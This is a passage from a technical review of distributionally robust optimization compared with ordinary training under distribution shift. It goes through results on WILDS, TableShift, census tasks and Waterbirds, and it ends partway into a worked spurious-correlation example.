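The differences on Camelyon17, PovertyMap and Amazon are small compared with the variation between training runs. The comparison also somewhat favors ERM, because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and other settings for ERM, then reused them for group DRO with its step size at the default value. Better tuning might improve group DRO by a point or two, but it would need to gain about seven points on each of iWildCam and RxRx1 to match ERM.

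On iWildCam, we can also compare ID scores. All the models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

| Measure on iWildCam | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | Group DRO, ID | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 37.5 | 23.9 |
| Accuracy | 75.7 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 72.7 |

If the baseline has a slope of 1 on the logit scale, group DRO's gain over the trend is much smaller with macro F1 than with accuracy. Its macro F1 falls by 9.5 points on the old cameras and 7.1 on the new ones. An ordinary model with the same drop in ID performance would score 23.3 on the new cameras, only 0.6 points below group DRO. With accuracy, group DRO has a $\tau$ of +1.1 and gains 5.6 points in $\rho$.

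That second figure is group DRO's most favorable result on any new-domain shift in WILDS, but it is weak evidence. Each method was run only three times, and accuracy on the new cameras had a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.5 points across runs. Accuracy also depends heavily on empty photographs, which make up about a third of the dataset and are more common at some cameras than at others. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 as the main measure because rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to monitor.

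Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumor tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, allows a cleaner comparison. ERM and group DRO had almost the same ID accuracy, 93.2 and 93.7 percent, so their accuracy at the new hospital can be compared without a baseline. This is useful because Miller and colleagues found no precise trend for this shift. Group DRO was 1.9 points less accurate at the new hospital, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, even with ten runs of each method. At a different hospital, which the researchers used to choose between models, group DRO was 0.6 points more accurate.

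FMoW would be the best WILDS dataset for a direct test, because its baseline has an $R^2$ of 0.984. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports OOD accuracy on FMoW for its own objective and two standard robust ones. The paper argues that CVaR is too pessimistic because the high-loss examples CVaR emphasizes may be mislabeled. In the proposed method, the worst-case distribution can give extra weight only to examples that a simple rule can pick out, such as all photographs with water in the background.

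| Training objective | FMoW, average | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.3 | 32.4 | 70.6 |
| CVaR DRO | 51.5 | 31.0 | 66.8 |
| Group DRO | 51.9 | 30.4 | 68.5 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO, linear version | not given | 32.3 | 71.2 |

CVaR and group DRO both have a negative $\tau$ in every column. On FMoW, the drops are several times the reported errors of 0.1 to 0.3 points. The differences on Camelyon17 are less certain because the errors there are 0.9 to 1.6 points. The constrained version removes most or all of the drop but does not clearly beat ERM. Without ID accuracies, we cannot tell whether CVaR and group DRO moved down along the line on FMoW or ended up above or below it.

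### Groups that were already in the training data

CivilComments is the exception among the WILDS datasets. Group DRO raised the score from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. A model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and its score is its lowest accuracy across comments mentioning different demographic groups. The problem is different because all of these groups occur in training, so they belong to group DRO's ambiguity set.

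Much of that gain may not require a worst-case objective. Two other methods, which penalize differences between groups, reached 65.6 and 66.3 percent. Koh and colleagues attribute these methods' gains to their sampling, which showed the models more examples from the minority groups. Group DRO used the same kind of sampling, which alone might account for about ten of its 14 points.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports both average and worst-group accuracy for this dataset and two others, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds, described earlier, pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and hair color is linked to gender in the training data.

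| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | CVaR DRO, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 92.3 / 57.2 | 92.3 / 60.2 | 88.5 / 70.0 |
| Waterbirds | 97.1 / 71.0 | 96.3 / 75.5 | 93.2 / 91.1 |
| CelebA | 95.4 / 46.9 | 82.2 / 64.7 | 92.3 / 88.4 |

These are gains in effective robustness if we count average accuracy as ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy as OOD accuracy. Neither objective raised average accuracy on any of the three datasets, so a baseline that rises with ID accuracy would predict no improvement for the worst group. The gain in $\rho$ is therefore at least $\tau$, which is 12.8 points for group DRO on CivilComments and 20.1 on Waterbirds. CVaR gained only 3.0 points on CivilComments, but it did so with the same average accuracy and without group labels for the training examples.

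These gains depended on some knowledge of the shift. Group DRO used labels for the same groups it was tested on. For the other methods, researchers used some group labels in the validation data to choose settings.

### Fifteen tabular tasks

Gardner and colleagues give the most complete set of paired accuracies. Their TableShift benchmark has 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days or whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The OOD data come from a part of the population left out of training, such as patients with a different source of admission or students at new schools. The shift gap of the best tree model ranges from −1.3 to −34.5 points.

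They compared 19 methods. Nine are ordinary models trained with ERM, including three that combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and a plain neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). The DRO methods were group DRO and DRO with chi-squared or CVaR ambiguity sets, and the results combine the last two as "DRO". All of these DRO methods trained an MLP, so the MLP trained with ERM is the natural parent for calculating $\tau$. They gave each method 100 tuning trials per task and kept the model with the highest ID validation accuracy.

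Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. This correlation does not give a baseline trend, because it mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Most models predict unemployment with about 97 percent ID and 96 percent OOD accuracy, while the MLP predicts the length of a stay in intensive care with only 60 percent ID and 54 percent OOD accuracy. Points from two such tasks would produce a high correlation even if higher ID accuracy did not improve OOD accuracy within either task.

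Within a single task, the relation can be strong or absent. Among the nine ERM-trained models, the correlation is 0.97 for predicting which colleges have low completion rates, but about −0.2 for predicting who voted in a presidential election. (The voting task has only 520 people in its ID test set, so sampling error could hide a real trend.)

On many tasks, accuracy is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. The tables show that on six of the 15 tasks, the chi-squared or CVaR model matches, to within 0.1 points, the ID and OOD accuracy of always giving the more common answer in the training population. For example, 2.9 percent of children in the ID data for the lead-exposure task have high blood lead levels, compared with 8.0 percent in the OOD data. Always answering "no" therefore scores 97.1 percent ID and 92.0 percent OOD, as does every method on that task, with or without DRO.

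On two of the six tasks, this behavior lowers DRO's OOD accuracy. In the hypertension task, 59.8 percent of people in the ID data do not have the condition, compared with 41.6 percent in the OOD data. The DRO model's ID and OOD accuracies are exactly these percentages. The ordinary MLP scores 66.4 and 58.3, so DRO's $\tau$ is −16.7 points. On home-equity loans, DRO has a $\tau$ of −10.7 for the same reason, although five of the nine ERM-trained models also match the constant rule there. Tuning used ID accuracy, so the procedure would not have revealed the problem.

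Four tasks are better suited to calculating $\rho$ because their ERM-trained models differ by more than a percentage point in ID accuracy, a logit line through those models explains at least half of the variation in OOD accuracy, and DRO outperforms the constant rule. The following values come from fitting that line separately for each task.

| Task | Baseline $R^2$ | Method | ID | OOD | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
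|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College completion | 0.95 | DRO | 95.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| | | Group DRO | 94.4 | 82.9 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Food stamps | 0.90 | DRO | 84.4 | 81.9 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| | | Group DRO | 84.0 | 81.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.92 | DRO | 62.8 | 57.8 | +0.5 | −3.4 |
| | | Group DRO | 63.9 | 60.0 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Public health insurance | 0.52 | DRO | 80.9 | 64.7 | −1.1 | +3.5 |

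Group DRO has no result for public health insurance because the training data there form a single domain.

On the public health insurance task, DRO scored 3.5 points higher on the OOD data than its parent, the ordinary MLP, with nearly the same ID accuracy and hundreds of thousands of test cases. But the MLP was 4.0 points below the line, so DRO only brought a weak model closer to the level of other ERM-trained models. CatBoost, trained with ERM, scored 69.0 percent OOD. Models also typically scatter more than two points around the baseline, so DRO's $\rho$ of −1.1 is compatible with zero.

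On college completion, DRO is almost exactly on the trend line, which is fairly tight. Its $\tau$ of +1.7 may be chance, because two repeat runs of the ordinary MLP scored 85.9 percent OOD, only 0.3 points below DRO. On hospital readmission, both DRO methods have a slightly positive $\rho$ and a negative $\tau$, but the slope of that line depends heavily on one weak model. Only the food stamps task has results with both measures positive, and they are no larger than the sampling error of about 0.3 to 0.4 points.

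If anything, the benchmark's design should have helped DRO. Gardner and colleagues kept only shifts that hurt the performance of well-tuned tree models, and when there was no obvious choice of OOD population, they picked the one on which those models' performance dropped most.

### Did the robust methods narrow the gap?

The finding mentioned earlier, that robust methods shrink the shift gap at the expense of ID accuracy, does not hold for group DRO in Gardner and colleagues' tables. The averages behind the finding cover ten tasks for the MLP but only nine for group DRO. The missing one is the student task, which has by far the largest gap, about 35 points. Gardner and colleagues could not practically run group DRO on it because it has about 700 training schools.

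| Method and tasks | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with ERM, ten tasks | 84.5 | 77.4 | −7.1 |
| MLP with ERM, nine shared tasks | 83.5 | 79.5 | −4.0 |
| Group DRO, nine shared tasks | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 |

On the same nine tasks, group DRO slightly lowers both accuracies and leaves the gap unchanged. The six domain generalization methods, which try to make a model behave similarly across training domains, also have no results for the student task. Their gaps over the nine tasks are between 4.6 and 6.6 points, so none narrowed the gap relative to the ordinary MLP either. Chi-squared and CVaR DRO, which ran on all ten tasks, average 84.3 and 77.3 percent, almost the same as the MLP.

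To test whether group DRO works better with a stronger model than an MLP, Gardner and colleagues combined it with three stronger neural networks on five tasks. On college completion, it lowered the OOD accuracy of all three by 0.9 to 4.4 points. On food stamps, the changes ranged from −2.1 to zero, and on voting from +0.3 to +1.1, which is within the sampling error of that test set. Gardner and colleagues suggest that group DRO may mainly improve weak models such as MLPs, but on the nine shared tasks its best $\tau$ against the ordinary MLP is only +0.2 points.

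### When the labels change their meaning

TableShift includes several kinds of shift, and Liu and colleagues asked whether the kind matters. They compared 22 methods, each with 200 combinations of settings, on census, taxi and traffic-accident data. In one example, a model trained on Californians predicts which people in Puerto Rico earn at least $50,000 a year.

Their analysis separates two reasons for a drop in performance. Either the new population contains more people who are hard to classify, or people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes. Let $L_P(x)$ be a model's expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the training distribution $P$, and $L_Q(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the new distribution $Q$. The method compares these on a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations:

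$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]\big).$$

The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only their relation to the labels, while the other two terms come from changes in the inputs. Without a shared distribution, the comparison would be impossible for some inputs. For example, a training set of people under 25 contains no information about outcomes at age 70.

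Accuracy dropped by more than eight points in 169 pairs of training and test populations. The main cause in at least 80 percent of these pairs was a changed relation between inputs and labels (the figure is 80 percent in one place in the paper and 87.2 percent in another). The researchers then examined seven pairs more closely.

| Shift | Drop in accuracy | Share of drop due to changed label relation | $R^2$ of ID and OOD accuracy |
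|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

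The two shifts that mainly change the inputs have the strongest linear relations. Liu and colleagues created one of them by changing the mix of younger and older Californians, because natural shifts of this kind were rare in their data. Changes in how the label depends on the inputs don't fully explain the weak fits. The taxi data have the largest share of this kind of change but a moderate $R^2$, while the accident data have a smaller share and almost no linear relation.

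They also fitted their lines differently from the baseline trends of Miller and colleagues, using ordinary percentages without a logit or probit transform and including every method and every combination of settings, even poor ones. These choices may explain part of the scatter, but an $R^2$ of 0.04 or 0.19 leaves so much unexplained that an individual model's $\rho$ would mean little.

The study's DRO methods were MLPs trained with chi-squared, CVaR and group DRO, along with versions of the first two designed to resist outliers. With settings chosen by ID accuracy, they were competitive on the taxi data, on moving house and on the shift from younger to older people, but did worse than other methods on the remaining four shifts. DRO was competitive on one of the two shifts with a reasonably strong linear relation and behind on the other.

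A model can have competitive OOD accuracy without being above the line. The tree ensembles, for example, did well on the new population in six of the seven cases, but their accuracy dropped about as much as that of other methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trees simply fitted the training population better. The DRO methods all used MLPs, so comparing them with the trees mixes the effect of the objective with that of the model.

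DRO's results varied widely with its settings. On the shift from California to Puerto Rico, its OOD accuracy improved notably when the researchers chose the settings that were most accurate on a small labeled sample from Puerto Rico, and tree ensembles also improved. The improvement came from information about Puerto Rico that ordinary DRO does not have.

Adding data on how well people spoke English helped even more. The census data for the income task lacked this information, which matters differently for earnings in California and Puerto Rico. Adding that one column reduced XGBoost's drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points when the model moved from California to Puerto Rico, but brought no significant improvement when it moved from California to South Dakota.

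Liu and colleagues also checked how much room older tabular benchmarks leave for improvement. They trained a model $f_P$ on the largest demographic group and measured its error on the smallest, $Q$, relative to the best error possible with the same kind of model:

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_Q(f_P)}{\min_f \mathrm{err}_Q(f)} - 1.$$

This relative regret is 10 percent if the model makes 11 errors for every 10 that the best model would make. It was small on five widely used comparisons, so a model trained on the majority was already close to the best for the minority, and DRO cannot show a large gain on such benchmarks. The regret was generally larger on the seven new shifts, so a better model for the new population exists, but a method may not be able to find it from the training population alone.

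### Larger comparisons since then

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, most recently expanded in August 2025) extends this work to eight datasets, 172 pairs of populations, 45 methods and 90,000 combinations of methods and settings. In these tests, robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. Because the paper enlarges the same study, it adds breadth but is not an independent replication.

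They also found that the kind of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. This matters for every comparison above that uses different kinds of model for DRO and ERM. An MLP trained with DRO may lose to CatBoost because it is an MLP, and it may beat an MLP trained with ERM because the latter was poorly tuned.

Namkoong's slides *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describe a related analysis of 10,000 DRO models, which compares trees, linear models and MLPs while varying the ambiguity set, its radius and the validation method. The kind of model mattered most. A given ambiguity set could help predict public insurance coverage but not income, or the reverse. DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state, which is closer than average accuracy to what DRO tries to optimize.

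In one experiment in the slides, Namkoong and colleagues trained LightGBM and XGBoost, instead of the model DRO usually trains, on the reweighted data that a DRO method had found to be the worst case. On the public insurance task, this improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states but greatly reduced overall accuracy across the states.

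## Why do worst-case objectives so often fail to help, and when do they succeed?

Group DRO scored lower than ERM on nine of the ten WILDS datasets, but it greatly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. These results differ because of how large networks fit their training data and what the data and the ambiguity set contain.

### When every training loss is near zero

DRO shifts weight toward examples with high losses. A large neural network can fit all its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves no high losses to upweight. If every loss is below some small number $\epsilon$, so is every weighted average that the ambiguity set allows. An ERM model that fits the data this well is already almost optimal for DRO.

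Sagawa and colleagues observed this when they trained networks with the usual settings until the networks fitted the training data. On CelebA, the ERM and group DRO models both had at least 99.9 percent training accuracy in every group and 41.1 percent test accuracy on the worst group. On MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, worst-group test accuracy was 65.7 percent with ERM and 66.4 percent with group DRO.

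Two models with near-zero training losses could still behave differently on new data, since many settings of a large network's parameters fit the same examples. But Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that in some settings training arrives at the same parameters regardless of the weights. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss, where each training step changes the parameters by

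$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^{(t)}\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the current weight of example $i$. Whatever the weights, the change is a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters both fits every example and differs from the starting point by such a combination.

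Suppose the training data are $x_1 = (1,1,0)$ with $y_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$ with $y_2 = -1$, and training starts from zero. The parameters $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-2)$ both fit the data exactly, but only $(1,0,-1)$ is a combination of the two inputs. ERM and DRO must therefore both end at $(1,0,-1)$ if they fit the data, even if DRO gives one example 99 percent of the weight during training.

Linear classifiers with logistic loss behave similarly. Their parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. For wide networks with squared loss, the difference between the outputs of the ERM and reweighted models shrinks to zero as the width grows. These results assume that each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR may violate that assumption because it gives most examples no weight at any one time. The linear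 squared-loss result doesn't need this assumption, only that the training losses go to zero.

A penalty on the parameters can make the methods produce different models, but only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data. If the training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, a wide network's outputs differ from those of unpenalized ERM by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In a test with six images of handwritten digits, ERM and group DRO found the same parameters under a weak penalty and different ones under a penalty 100 times as strong.

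This theory covers linear and extremely wide models trained for an unlimited time, and real networks may behave differently. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the usual settings reached 76.9 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.0 percent for ERM, although both models fitted every training image. Vanishing losses probably do not explain DRO's weak results on tabular data, because the labels in many of those tasks are too hard to predict for a well-tuned model to fit them all. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that DRO did not significantly improve on ERM in DomainBed and WILDS even when training stopped early.

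### Reweighting and missing examples

Even when losses stay well above zero, a DRO solution is closely related to ordinary training on a different mix of the same data. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, proved this for a finite set of distributions, such as labeled groups, whose expected losses $C_1, \dots, C_K$ are differentiable. At any local minimum $\theta^*$ of the DRO objective, there are nonnegative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one and satisfy

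$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \nabla C_k(\theta^*) = 0.$$

If no such weights existed, some small change to the parameters would lower all $K$ losses, including the largest, so $\theta^*$ would not be a minimum.

When the losses are convex, as they usually are for linear models, a zero gradient guarantees a minimum, so the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss on data that mix the groups in the proportions $\lambda_k$. For a neural network, the zero gradient could instead mark a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give the example of the losses $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a negligible extra term. The larger of the two is lowest at $w = 0$, where both equal 0.76. Their average is highest there and falls to 0.48 at $w = 1$, so ERM on an equal mix would move away from the DRO solution. Słowik and Bottou suspect that large networks often avoid this problem, but say they would need more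 evidence to conclude this firmly.

DRO is still useful because it finds the proportions, which nobody knows in advance, but no choice of proportions can supply examples that the data lack. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained models without the smallest group in each of three datasets and measured accuracy on that group. In Colored MNIST, models classify handwritten digits whose color is misleadingly linked to the label.

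| Dataset | ERM, group missing | Group DRO, group missing | Group DRO, group included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 61.4 | 90.6 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 63.0 | 89.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.9 | 3.4 | 73.1 |

The missing Waterbirds group has only 56 images, yet including them raised group DRO's accuracy by 29 points. Without them, group DRO still beat ERM by 13 points, perhaps because the remaining data include landbirds on water, where a water background does not mean a waterbird. Kim and colleagues' new method reached 87.3 percent on Waterbirds without labeled training images from the missing group, but it used 56 unlabeled images from that group and a small labeled sample for tuning. It therefore had information about the shift that ordinary DRO lacks.

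*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that look for features with a stable relation to the label across several training environments. If the misleading features behave the same way in every environment, even unlimited data from those environments may not be enough to identify the stable ones. This is a limit on the information in the data, so switching to DRO would not remove it.

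Słowik and Bottou (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* that DRO cannot achieve a lower expected loss on a group than the best model of the same kind for that group alone. If even that model is unacceptable, they advise fixing the data or the model before trying DRO. For example, if one group's pictures come from a bad camera, its loss will stay high whatever the parameters, and DRO could make results much worse on every other group for a small improvement on that one.

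### Shifts outside the ambiguity set

Data from a new hospital or camera usually fall outside the set of distributions for which DRO offers a guarantee. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that when the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, making it large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also bring in changes that could never occur.

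Waterbirds shows how large a ball may need to be. Suppose we want a chi-squared ball to include the distribution that puts equal weight on the 56 waterbirds on land and none on the other training images. For a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the radius must be at least

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right),$$

which is about 42 here, compared with 0.5 in the simulation by Duchi and Namkoong described earlier. A ball this large also includes the equal-weight distribution on any other 56 training images, such as the 56 blurriest. Group DRO can put all its weight on the waterbirds on land too, but its ambiguity set contains only mixtures of the four groups.

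*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the same trade-off in theory and simulations. Part of DRO's error bound vanishes once the ambiguity set covers the new distribution, but another part grows with the size of the set and eventually dominates. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by building the set with a generative model, so that the set can contain new inputs without including many unrealistic ones.

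*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that, with a loss that counts errors, DRO over a divergence ball has the same best classifiers as ERM when the worst-case error rate is below 100 percent. With the smoother losses that people use in training, the best classifiers for the two methods can differ.

### Mislabeled and atypical examples

Suppose 2 percent of the training labels are wrong. A good model will have high losses on those examples because it predicts the correct labels instead. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.05$ trains on the 5 percent of examples with the highest losses, so up to two-fifths of its weight could go to mislabeled examples.

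*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found evidence of this problem in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether someone will commit another crime within two years. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time discarding the 200 with the highest losses under ERM. Both DRO methods became stable and performed well. When the researchers randomly flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, DRO again became inaccurate and unstable, while ERM got only slightly worse.

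The label-flipping test is the stronger evidence, because removing a fifth of the data by loss may also remove correctly labeled people whose behavior is hard to predict, and DRO is meant to help those people.

Their remedy, DORO, ignores the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy. The groups for CelebA and CivilComments differ from those in the earlier comparisons.

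| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | CVaR, average / worst group | CVaR with DORO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

On CelebA, DORO improves on plain CVaR by ten points in average accuracy and almost six points in worst-group accuracy, which suggests that plain CVaR was putting much of its weight on outliers. DORO's advantage over ERM is much less certain on CivilComments, where the worst-group confidence intervals overlap, and it is tiny on COMPAS.

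DORO ignores the examples with the highest loss, but an example can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because it belongs to a rare group. The smallest CelebA group makes up about 0.8 percent of the data, so ignoring the 1 percent of examples with the highest loss could remove the whole group. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and fell when $\epsilon$ was larger.

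Plain CVaR also worked best on CelebA with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, far above the smallest group's share. At that setting, no example can have more than ten times its normal weight, so the smallest group can receive at most 8 percent of the total. The guarantee for that group would require a larger ambiguity set that allows it all the weight, but the smaller set gave better results.

### Group DRO on Waterbirds

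Group labels help because they identify which difficult examples matter. In the Waterbirds task that Sagawa and colleagues designed, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 percent of each type appears on the matching background in the training data. A model that used only the background would be right on 95 percent of the training images but wrong about every waterbird on land.

The test set has equal numbers of each bird type on land and water, which gives enough images to measure accuracy in the rare groups. The researchers compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data, so the average still estimates in-distribution accuracy.

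| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the data fit | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping, after one pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Tuned for worst-group accuracy | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one and kept both networks from fitting every training image. ERM then fit the rare groups poorly because they hardly affect its average loss, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for group DRO. The penalty also reduced the difference between training and test accuracy, so much of this advantage carried over to new images. Strong regularization therefore allows group DRO to work, even though it makes ERM worse on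 the rare groups.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group $g$, where $n_g$ is its number of training images and $C$ is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

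If we again treat average accuracy as ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy as OOD accuracy, the tuned group DRO model has a $\tau$ of +27.7 points relative to the tuned ERM model. Its gain in $\rho$ is even larger because its ID accuracy is 3.5 points lower. The early-stopped models have almost equal ID accuracy, but the group DRO model's OOD accuracy is 79.3 points higher.

The departure from the trend can be this large because the smallest group has little influence on average accuracy. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60 to 91 percent would add less than 0.4 points to the average. Testing on that group alone makes its images about 86 times as common as they were in training. Mania and Sra's explanation of the trend requires that the shift not greatly change how often each pattern of successes and failures occurs, and a shift this extreme can easily violate that condition.

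The conditions also favored group DRO. The researchers tested it on the same groups they had labeled in the training data, so its ambiguity set covered the test distribution. They also tuned the models on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and expected tuning to be harder and noisier with one as skewed as the training data.

The group labels do not have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared to 86.7 percent with the correct labels and 37.8 percent with ERM.

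Much of the gain comes from balancing the groups rather than from the worst-case objective. Sampling each group equally often and minimizing the average loss gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 percent for group DRO. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling reached 64.8 percent, slightly below ERM's 66.4 and well below group DRO's 77.7. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasized the rare group there, whereas group DRO adjusts the group weights during training as the groups' losses change.

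### Newer ambiguity sets and changes within groups

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) combines known groups with some protection against outliers by enlarging group DRO's ambiguity set to allow for contaminated data. On CivilComments, with 16 groups defined by the identity mentioned and the label, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy in the comparison, 49.4 points above ERM's. Its average accuracy was 6.3 points lower than ERM's but higher than group DRO's. Chi-squared DRO, which does not use the groups, scored only 24.7 percent on the worst group.

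Group DRO is less reliable when the groups themselves change between training and test. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changed CelebA's smallest group, blond men, so that none wore glasses in the training data and all did in the test data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, from 89.3 percent on the original data.

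They then enlarged the ambiguity set so that each group could also shift a limited distance in the network's feature space, with more room for smaller groups. This raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1 percent and lowered average accuracy by only about a point, but worst-group accuracy was still 18 points below what the same method scored on the original data. Jo and colleagues did not report ERM results for the changed groups, so we can't tell how much of group DRO's advantage remained.

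In a similar test on Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy appeared to improve from 90.6 to 91.7 percent because the original dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1 percent on the original task, so the change of species lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points.

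## Does the trend fail on tests that target spurious correlations?

Group DRO made its largest gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where ordinary models rely on a feature that misleads them about the rarest group. It mostly failed on new cameras, hospitals and states, where nobody had shown that models relied on such a feature. So the negative results may come from tests that lack the problem robust objectives are meant to solve. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset of its own, raises this objection to DomainBed and to several WILDS datasets. FMoW's shift to later years, for example, does not reverse a correlation that held in training. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls such a reversal a correlation shift, and notes that researchers had long focused on diversity shift, where the domains simply look different.

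### A chest tube as a shortcut

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps a model on its training distribution but does not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a chest X-ray dataset in which images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model learned to use the tube as a cue, so it could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not yet been treated.

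A small calculation shows how this can reverse the trend. Let $y = 1$ for a collapsed lung and $y = -1$ for a healthy one, with both equally common. The model measures the lung's appearance, $x_1$, and signs of a tube, $x_2$, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance one. The mean of $x_1$ is $y$ at every hospital. The mean of $x_2$ is $y$ at the training hospital but $cy$ at a new one. If the model answers with the sign of $x_1 + w x_2$, then

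$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+cw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

| Reliance on the tube, $w$ | ID | OOD, link reversed ($c=-1$) | OOD, no link ($c=0$) | OOD, weaker link ($c=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 85.6 |

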